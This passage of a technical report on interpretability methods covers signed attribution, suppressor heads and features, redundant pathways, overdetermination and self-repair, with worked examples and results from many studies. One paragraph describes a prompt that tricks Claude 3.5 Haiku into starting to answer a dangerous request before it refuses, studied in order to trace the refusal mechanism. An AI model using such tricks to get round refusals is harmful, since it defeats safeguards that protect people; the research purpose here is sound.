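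Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran the largest test of individual edges. They wanted graphs small enough to use on long conversations, so they trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole turn instead of on single tokens. They built graphs for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using these SAEs and two alternatives, and tested the 40 edges with the highest weights in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In each intervention, they added one unit of the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the target feature's preactivation.

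The sign of the effect matched the sign of the edge nearly 100% of the time, and at least 95% in every graph. This is much better than any ranking in this report has done, but the test is also easier. It covers only the strongest edges and measures the effect on the next feature instead of the output. One unit is also probably a small change for this model, so the gradient ought to predict the direction of the effect. If "highest" means most positive, the test also included no negative edges.

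The edges' sizes agreed less well with the measured effects, and the correlations fell as conversations grew from two turns to six. Der and colleagues attribute the fall to higher-order effects that build up over longer texts. Part of the fall may come from how the weights and effects are compared. An edge weight includes the source feature's activity, but the intervention adds one unit whatever the activity is. For example, two sources in turns of equal length might have activities of 10 and 1, and one added unit of each might change the target by 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The edge weights would then be in a ratio of 2 to 1 and the measured effects in a ratio of 1 to 5, even though everything is linear. Differences in turn length also distort the comparison, because the weights are averages over the source turn while the intervention affects all of its tokens. Longer conversations have more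 turns whose lengths can differ.

Completeness and replacement scores rose with conversation length in the same graphs. Error nodes can therefore account for less of the computation in a graph even as its edges agree less well with interventions. High scores on these two measures don't replace testing the graph with interventions.

Mazur and colleagues got results close to the original 0.72 in a very different kind of model. Across 30 target features in FLUX.1, the rank correlation between their graphs and ablations in the original model was 0.658 with a budget of 500 backward passes per graph and 0.691 with 1,500. Tripling the computation improved agreement only slightly, so most of the remaining disagreement probably doesn't come from unfinished graphs.

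Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is better than simpler methods at choosing features to change. Image generators tend to ignore unusual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The researchers suppressed the feature for red together with three companion features, using different methods to choose the companions. An annotator who didn't know which method had been used judged the images. Each row of the table covers 240 images.

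| Companion features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| None (red feature only) | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen from the graph were better than those chosen by co-activation at producing the right colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed the object less often. The researchers chose them by looking in the graph for features that linked the object to red and had positive edges to the red feature. This relied on edge signs and feature meanings, neither of which an influence score contains.

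## Features that suppress the output

A suppression feature is one whose normal activity lowers the output under study. An unsigned influence score ignores the direction of the effect, so it can rank a suppression feature first. These features are easy to mistake for causes of a behaviour under any ranking method, because many are most active when the behaviour occurs.

### A suppressor that rises with the output

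Suppose that some evidence e in the prompt drives the output y, and that a suppressor s grows with the same evidence:

s = 0.5e

y = e − 0.8s

If e is 10, then s is 5 and the output y is 10 − 4 = 6. If e is 20, then s is 10 and y is 12. y is always 1.2 times s, so the two are perfectly correlated across inputs. But removing s when e is 10 raises y from 6 to 10.

The correlation exists because e drives both quantities. In the same way, air conditioners use the most power on the hottest days, but switching one off makes the room hotter. Different scores for s lead to very different predictions:

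| Score for s when e = 10 | Value | Predicted output without s |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope × activity | 6 | 0 |
| Absolute contribution, read as support | 4 | 2 |
| Signed contribution | −4 | 10 |

Only the signed contribution is right. The suppressor s also makes the direct contribution of the evidence e larger than its ablation effect. The direct contribution of e is 10, but removing e lowers the output by only 6 because s disappears too.

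### Heads that lower the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found suppressors of this kind in GPT-2 Small while studying the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". They replaced each attention head's output at the final token with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits only through paths that avoid other attention heads, so they measured something close to a direct effect. Replacing three of the heads greatly lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", while replacing two others, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number), greatly raised it.

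The three helpful heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. To check this, they simulated each head attending perfectly to a single name. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens whose logits the negative name movers lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head. The model still preferred the right name on 99.3% of prompts, because the two heads only reduce its margin.

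Researchers can easily leave such heads out of an explanation without noticing. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that had no negative name movers and no backup heads (heads that take over when the name movers are removed). Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while their complete circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit's flaws appeared only when they removed further parts from both the circuit and the model and compared the results. Matching the model's output is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes the suppressors. Some search methods do find them. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) recovers both negative name movers and presents this as an advantage over ACDC.

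### Copy suppression on ordinary text

A head that lowers the right answer looks like a defect, but the sentences in this task are unusual because the name the model is about to copy is always correct. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has one main role, which works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
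2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit, which makes other completions, such as "war", more likely.

The head reads the model's current prediction and suppresses it. The more confident the prediction, the more strongly the head attends to the predicted token's earlier occurrence, much as s rises with e in the worked example.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues gave the head a query representing a prediction of one token and compared how strongly that query matched each token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token. For 85% of tokens, when the head attended to the token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

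They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of an attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages and calculated

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only this mechanism) / (KL divergence without the head's direct effect)

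McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour. The rest remains unexplained, and they can't say exactly when or how strongly copy suppression will operate in a given context.

Ablating the head improves the model's answer on the sentences about John and Mary, but makes its predictions on web text worse on average. When McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, 80% of the sampled predictions were cases of copy suppression. They also found signs of the same mechanism in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models.

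### Late MLPs that lower the leading token

MLPs can act as suppressors too. McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, using 1,209 factual prompts. Late MLPs often had a negative direct effect, meaning that removing only their direct contribution would raise the token's logit. These MLPs read the residual stream, where the prediction has already built up, and lower the leading token's logit. The reduction is large when the attention layers strongly support that token, and ablating those layers makes it smaller.

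McGrath and colleagues point out that an MLP of this kind may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because it responds to the model's own intermediate prediction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but in this case they might learn little except that the model was confident about the next token.

### How a suppressing head develops

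Those studies examined finished models, whereas *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed suppression through training, using saved checkpoints of Pythia models. Early in training, these models prefer the repeated name for a time. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" on only 32% of IOI prompts, although its general language modelling was improving steadily.

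One cause was a group of heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference at this stage. Another cause was that a head that later lowers the repeated name's logit was still almost inactive. Dahiya and Blondin identified this head at the end of training, because replacing its output worsened the logit difference most, and then traced it back through training.

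| Training step | Attention to the repeated name | Head's output in the direction of that name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

A head chosen for its importance at the end of training tends to look less important earlier, so the table alone is not strong evidence. Dahiya and Blondin got stronger evidence by copying the head's final parameters into the model at step 2,000 and changing nothing else. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value of 3.79. In the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same experiment moved the logit difference 68% and 41% of the way.

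The sign of an intervention's effect can also reverse during training. At step 2,000, disrupting the activations at the second mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.95, but at the end of training the same disruption lowered it by 4.12.

### Suppression is relative to an output

The Pythia head and the negative name movers both lower the logit of a name, but they have opposite effects on the logit difference. The Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name, "John", so it is a suppressor if the output under study is that logit, but it increases the difference. The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary", which also reduces the difference.

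Suppression also helps the model answer negated questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies heads in Gemma 3-12B that lower the original answer when a question is negated. For one of these heads, the researchers replaced the part of its output that came from the answer tokens with its value from the question without the negation. This raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129, making that answer about 14% more likely, but lowered the new answer's log-probability by only 0.028. In one example, the negation changed the answer from "Red" to "Blue", but the change in the head's output favoured words related to black. Different heads may therefore lower the old answer and raise the new one, so a score for one answer may miss heads that matter for the other.

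### Features that suppress other features

A feature can also affect the output by keeping another feature inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "known answer" features do this to "can't answer" features. Anthropic researchers tested this mechanism in both directions in a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. When they amplified the "known answer" features on a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, Haiku stopped declining to answer and named an apparently random sport. When they inhibited those features on a question about Michael Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

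The same mechanism may explain some of Haiku's false answers. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline to answer. Contrary to expectation, activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

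Mazur and colleagues found a similar relationship in the image generator FLUX.1. One feature is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges to other features, including cat features. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. On 36 images generated from dog prompts, they reversed this feature's contribution, suppressed the dog features, or did both.

| Intervention | Images with a cat |
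|---|---|
| Reverse the suppressor | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features strongly | 1 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features less strongly and reverse the suppressor | 13 of 36 |

Reversing the suppressor alone had no effect, so a researcher who tested features one at a time would have dismissed it. Mazur and colleagues had expected this, because other features still represented the dog. The increase to 13 suggests that the suppressor matters once those features are weaker. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested the weaker suppression of the dog features by itself, because the third intervention differs from the second in two ways.

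### Features that hold a default answer in place

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows why it matters to know what an ablation did. It studies an experiment in which researchers add a direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Gemma 3-27B reports an injected thought in roughly 40% of these trials and in none of the trials without an injection.

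The researchers scored transcoder features by their direct contribution to the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and called the 200 features with the most negative scores gates. Many of the gates are most active when nothing has been injected and become less active as the injection gets stronger. The gates keep the model at its default answer, "No", and it can report an injection only when their activity is reduced.

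Ablating the gates on trials with an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. "Ablation" in this study means resetting a feature to its activity without an injection, which for a gate usually means turning it back up. The drop is therefore consistent with the gates suppressing detection rather than helping it. Setting the gates to zero should instead favour "Yes". Copying the gates' reduced activity into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials.

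The negative scores therefore identified features that control the answer, but ablating the 200 features with the most positive scores, those that most favoured "Yes", made no meaningful difference to detection. A feature's direct contribution can have the right sign and still be too small, or too easily replaced, to affect the answer.

The features that suppress the gates act much earlier. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each responding to particular kinds of injected direction. For six example concepts, ablating all of these features roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. They favour "Yes" indirectly, by suppressing a feature that favours "No", so a score for their direct contribution to the logits leaves out this effect.

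### Lost signs and wrong signs

When ablating a top-ranked feature raises the output, the feature's signed score may already have been negative. In the worked example, the regular contribution of s is −4, and the gates and the dog suppressor both had negative values in the original analyses. If a ranking by absolute value hides the sign, the score is still correct and the ranking has been misread.

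In other cases the signed score is itself wrong. A regression gives s a score of +6, and no amount of care in reading it will reveal that s is a suppressor. Direct contributions can have the wrong sign too, if a feature acts mainly by suppressing another suppressor. Suppose that a feature k slightly lowers the output but also turns s down:

s = 0.5e − k

y = e − 0.8s − 0.25k

If e is 10 and k is 2, then s is 3 and y is 10 − 2.4 − 0.5 = 7.1. Removing k raises s to 5 and lowers y to 6. The direct contribution of k is −0.5, but its total effect is +1.1. The gradient would reflect the total effect because it includes the path through s.

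A gradient can have the wrong sign if it leaves out a path through attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread paper describes a prompt that tricks Haiku into starting to answer a dangerous request. After one sentence, Haiku writes "However" and refuses. Setting the "new sentence" features to zero with attention held fixed made Haiku mostly skip "However" and refuse directly, so the features seemed to oppose a direct refusal. When the features were zero but attention could change, Haiku kept complying. Haiku needed those features to refuse at all, but an attribution graph with fixed attention could not show this.

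A researcher can tell a lost sign from a wrong one by writing down the signed prediction before the ablation. When single SAE features are ranked by gradients, lost signs are probably the more common problem, because the gradient had the right sign for most ablations in Guo and colleagues' tests. Wrong signs are much more likely when the ranking comes from correlations or probes.

### What suppressors may be for

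Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the token that actually comes next, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Wang and colleagues therefore speculated that the negative name movers let the model hedge. Suppose that copying an earlier word is right 80% of the time, but the model gives the copied word a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01. Its average loss is

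−0.8 × ln(0.99) − 0.2 × ln(0.01) ≈ 0.93

If a suppressor lowers the probability of the copied word to 0.8, the average loss falls to 0.50. The suppressor improves the model even though it makes the right answer less likely in four cases out of five. On a test set that contains only those four cases, the suppressor would appear to make the model worse.

McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in GPT-2 Small concentrate the model's predictions on fewer tokens and make it more overconfident, while head 10.7 spreads the predictions out and reduces overconfidence more than any other head. (They also write that removing the head's direct effect makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts their finding and is probably a slip.) They caution that better calibration might be a side effect. The head may have formed to correct earlier layers that copy words too readily, or to counter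 GPT-2's tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same matrix to represent input and output tokens.

The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and still develop suppressing heads. In Pythia, copying develops before suppression, which fits the idea that suppression corrects excessive copying. That order is also consistent with calibration, because copying can't make a model overconfident until the model has learned to copy. Dahiya and Blondin note that the order might also come from the training data.

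Not every component that opposes the right answer is useful. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which models often complete with "bird". Late attention layers were partly responsible, because they promoted words associated with "fly" whether or not the sentence was negated. Disabling these layers, by letting the final token attend only to itself and the first token, raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These are the best results over all possible starting layers, so the typical gain is smaller. The layers lower the logit difference mainly by raising the wrong answer, and there is no evidence that this is a form of hedging. A negative score alone is not enough to distinguish a shortcut like this from a suppressor that improves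 the model's predictions elsewhere.

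## Redundant pathways

A feature can contribute to an output and still have no ablation effect if another active feature can produce the output on its own. In this kind of redundancy, both features are active in the original run, and neither has to change when the other is ablated.

### Two causes that are each enough

Take two features with activities a = 1 and b = 1, and an output

y = min(1, a + b)

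Suppose two features each equal 1, and the output y is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either feature leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient is zero for each feature, because a small change leaves the sum above the cap. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to criticise both ablations and gradients. Integrated Gradients raises both features together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each feature is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each scores the average, 0.5.

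| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activity | 0 for each | Would a small change to this feature matter? |
| Remove one feature | 0 for each | Does the output need this feature when the other is present? |
| Remove both features | 1 for the pair | Does the output need at least one of them? |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.5 for each | What share of the rise from 0 to 1 goes to this feature? |
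| Start with both at zero and restore one | 1 for each | Is this feature enough by itself? |

Single ablation, joint ablation and Integrated Gradients thus give 0, 1 and 0.5, and all three are correct. A researcher who ranked features by Integrated Gradients and then ablated them one at a time would find two top-ranked features whose ablation has no effect. As with softmax redistribution, estimating single ablations more accurately wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

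The methods don't conflict in a linear model like the earlier three-feature example, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that this also holds for Integrated Gradients if the baseline is zero. If the methods disagree, the output isn't linear in the features, but redundancy is only one possible reason.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies philosophical work on overdetermination to neural networks. Most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual test, in which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test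 neither rock broke it. Ablating features one at a time applies the same test, so it misses features that are each sufficient for the effect. Mueller separates this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Heads that take over after an ablation are cases of preemption.

Mueller also argues that the missed causes are unlikely to be a random sample. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so ablating one component at a time could systematically miss those kinds.

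Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them and survives because they ducked, but they would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, ablations can confirm every edge on a path through an attribution graph even if removing the first feature has no effect on the output.

Conversely, keeping only features that affect the output can hide the inputs to those features. In an earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists, a feature for "next item in a sequence" appeared in layer 3 with no inputs. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activity as the target and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

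As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

### Split and copied features

Some redundancy comes from the SAE's feature dictionary rather than the model. Suppose a model represents a concept by one direction with activity 2, and later layers respond to min(1, activity). Removing the direction lowers the response from 1 to 0. If an SAE splits this activity between two nearly parallel features with activity 1 each, removing either feature leaves enough activity for a full response, so the features are redundant even though the direction is necessary.

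Splitting a concept across features hides the effect completely only because the response is capped. If later layers responded linearly, each of two features would have half the effect, and each of 20 would have a twentieth, which a researcher might mistake for no effect.

Near-duplicates are common enough that SAE developers try to reduce them. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures the share of features whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of another feature in the same dictionary. In SAEs made of several smaller networks, called experts, this share was high when only one expert processed each input and much lower when two or more did, so the amount of duplication depends partly on the SAE's design.

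Copies of a feature in successive layers are a second source of redundancy. For example, separate SAEs at layers 8 and 9 may both contain a "Copenhagen" feature. If layer 9 only receives the information from layer 8, ablating the first copy also removes the second. If the MLPs in both layers write the information independently, ablating one copy leaves the other in place. Ablating the earlier copy and measuring the later one can distinguish these cases, which a list of similar features in neighbouring layers can't do.

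### Small effects in an aircraft classifier

A small ablation effect does not by itself establish redundancy. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an image classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and trained an SAE on the classifier's last stage of features. Sharma picked eight SAE features that seemed to represent visible parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and ablated each one on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

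| Intervention | Average fall in the right class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the feature at its most active location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Zero the feature at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blur the image around that location | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and locations, and proposes ablating groups of related features as future work. The blurring results don't show how much of the effect comes from the chosen features, because blurring also removes everything else in the region and produces an unusual image.

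The SAE's position suggests that these features contribute weakly rather than being redundant in the way a and b are. Only average pooling and the classifier's final layers come after the SAE, so the features' effects on the logits should roughly add up, and one feature is unlikely to make another unnecessary. Pooling also explains why zeroing one of 49 locations has so little effect.

Unlike the logits, the predicted class changes only when another class's logit overtakes the correct class's. If ten features each contribute 1 to a lead of 10, removing any one of them lowers the lead by exactly its contribution but leaves the prediction unchanged. The prediction is then overdetermined even though the logits are additive.

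### Removing one part and removing several

When pathways are redundant, ablating them together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this pattern in a language model built with explicit logic units. Ablating one unit that distinguished function words from content words changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of log-probability), while ablating a block of units did more damage than expected from the single effects. The paper recommends removing a feature's direction from the activations, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

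Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for redundant edges in GPT-2 by ablating activations in a normal run and by restoring them in a corrupted one. They used the term "OR edges" for edges found only by restoring, because the receiving component needs just one of them. Removing one OR edge hardly changed the output, but that is almost true by definition, so removing whole circuits is a better test. Removing circuits found by the combined search did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, which in their analysis misses OR edges entirely. A gradient-based ranking can therefore omit edges that matter together.

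Finding two circuits that each perform a task on their own is weaker evidence of redundancy. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of edges in GPT-2 that each solved the IOI task perfectly with all other edges set to zero. The sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. But removing the first set from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, although 93% of the second set's edges remained. If the sets were interchangeable, the second should have kept the model working. The search also favoured sets whose removal breaks the task.

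In the same paper, testing edges one at a time missed a large joint effect. Removing any one of three particular edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two left it at about 31%. Simple redundancy doesn't explain this result, because the edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to head 10.7, then to the output, rather than parallel routes.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons on two-step questions. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate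 answer in 28 of 32 cases. In each of those 28 cases, some subset of one to eight neurons was enough to produce this effect, and in 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough.

The switch to the wrong answer was overdetermined, since changing either subset was enough to cause it, which means the right answer needed both. Such alternative subsets were more common when the model's original preference was weak. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it led by more, though Yavuz chose this threshold after seeing some of the data.

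The neurons' effects were mostly additive. The sum of single effects typically explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a clear interaction. However, Yavuz selected the neurons by their single effects and by gradient estimates. A neuron with a perfect substitute scores zero on both, so Yavuz would probably never have included it in a group.

Researchers also use "redundancy" for the opposite pattern, in which the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects, whereas in the two-cause example it is larger. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating related features in pairs produced 74% of the sum of their single effects, and ablating them in threes produced 59%. This happens when removing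 one feature already causes most of the loss, or when the measured quantity can't fall much further. Ablating such features one at a time does reveal their effects, and adding up those effects, if anything, exaggerates the features' importance.

### Ablating groups

The simplest remedy is to ablate suspected substitutes together, which takes one run per group. A researcher might group features with similar directions, features active on the same inputs, or nodes with the same meaning in an attribution graph. Ablating a larger group tends to do more damage whatever the group contains, so the researcher needs to compare the result with ablations of matched groups, as Hoang and colleagues did.

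Group ablation misses any substitute outside the group, and it doesn't show which members matter. Members with opposite effects can also cancel each other out. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing the 50 top-ranked features lowered a probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, but removing the top 100 partly restored it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter test for cancellation, which requires that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant components leave the output unchanged. Two components that cancel each other fail this test because removing only one changes the output. But the test doesn't determine which of two redundant features is important. For y = min(1, a + b), calling a important and b unimportant passes the test, and so does the reverse.

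### Measuring interactions

A pairwise interaction term compares a joint ablation with the two single ones. If E is the fall in the output,

I(a, b) = E(a and b removed) − E(a removed) − E(b removed)

The table gives its value for three outputs that all equal 1 when a = b = 1. It also gives the Shapley value, which is an average over orderings and the basis of SHAP.

| Output | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
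|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

A positive interaction indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates that the features work only in combination. Many papers calculate interactions by adding features to an empty baseline, which reverses both signs.

Testing features in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more. With y = min(1, a + b + c) and all three features at 1, removing any two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, but removing all three lowers y by 1. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an output that depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Some standard pairwise scores are zero in this case, and others misleadingly spread the three-way effect over the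 pairs. The paper's alternative compares what a feature adds by itself with the least and the most it adds in any context. In the two-cause example, a adds 1 by itself and 0 when b is present, so its whole contribution counts as redundant. An exact calculation requires testing every combination of features, which the paper does for ten attention heads in GPT-2.

### Shapley values and the cost of combinations

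In the two-cause example, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5:

Shapley value of a = average over orderings of [y(earlier features and a) − y(earlier features)]

A feature with a perfect substitute therefore still gets credit, and the Shapley values add up to the total effect. But a value of 0.5 doesn't predict the effect of removing one feature. The Shapley value is 0.5 in all three rows of the table, while removing one feature lowers the output by 0.5, 0 or 1, depending on the row.

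Integrated Gradients gives the same values in these three cases but not in general. If a = 1 and b = 3 in the capped example, either feature alone still reaches the cap, so the Shapley values remain 0.5 each. Integrated Gradients gives 0.25 to a and 0.75 to b, because b rises faster along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a similar example and calls the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. It also warns that Shapley values require mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

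The number of runs limits all of these methods. The table uses 200 orderings as an example of a sample.

| Method | Runs for n features | 12 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | n | 12 | 100 |
| Single and pairwise ablations | n + n(n − 1)/2 | 78 | 5,050 |
| Shapley values from 200 orderings | 200n | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | 4,096 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many features there are, while testing every subset is practical only for a short list of features. If that list is chosen using single ablations or gradients at the original run, it can leave out the redundant features that subset testing is meant to find. Integrated Gradients or restoring features one at a time is a safer way to choose the list, although restoring misses features that work only in combination.

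Another option is to learn which sets are worth testing. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) repeatedly draw sets of attention heads and patch the heads in each set together. Heads from sets with large effects become more likely to be drawn again, and the sets start large and shrink during the search. On all three language models they tested, this produced better circuits than a search over single heads. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of candidates, but the result is again a ranking with one number per head, so it doesn't show which heads can substitute for each other.

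## Self-repair after ablation

In self-repair, later components change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of the removed feature's contribution. A feature can therefore make a large direct contribution to the output, and get a high attribution score, even though removing it has little effect. Redundancy also hides a feature's importance, but without any change elsewhere in the model.

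### The size of the offset

Self-repair is the gap between the two effects defined at the start:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Only the total effect includes the response of later components. Suppose a feature has a direct effect of 2.0 on a logit.

| Share offset by later components | Amount restored | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
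| 110% | 2.2 | −0.2 |

Suppose a feature directly adds 2.0 to a logit. If self-repair offsets 60% of that contribution, ablating the feature lowers the logit by only 0.8, which makes the feature look less than half as important as its direct contribution suggests. If self-repair offsets 110%, ablation raises the logit by 0.2, so the feature appears to work against the output. Both measurements are correct, but only the total effect, which ablation measures, predicts what happens when someone removes the feature.

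Comparing the direct and total effects of an ablation also helps distinguish self-repair from redundancy. Self-repair requires the direct effect to be larger than the total effect. With redundancy, both effects can be zero, as when feature a is removed from the capped output min(1, a + b) and both features were at 1.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case of self-repair in 2022. When they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 Small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the lost function. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating all three name movers changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

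McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in whole layers. In a 32-layer Chinchilla model, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other factual prompts and added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the others hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

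The repair was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. At that layer, almost all of the repair came from late MLPs suppressing the leading token less, rather than from attention layers promoting it more.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads form because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

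### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads in several Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

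Many heads in the later layers of every model tested showed some self-repair. It was incomplete on average but varied greatly between tokens. Later components restored anywhere from almost none of a head's direct effect to more than all of it, and in the latter case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects with no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

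One is normalisation. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and every logit grows. If only the normalisation responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

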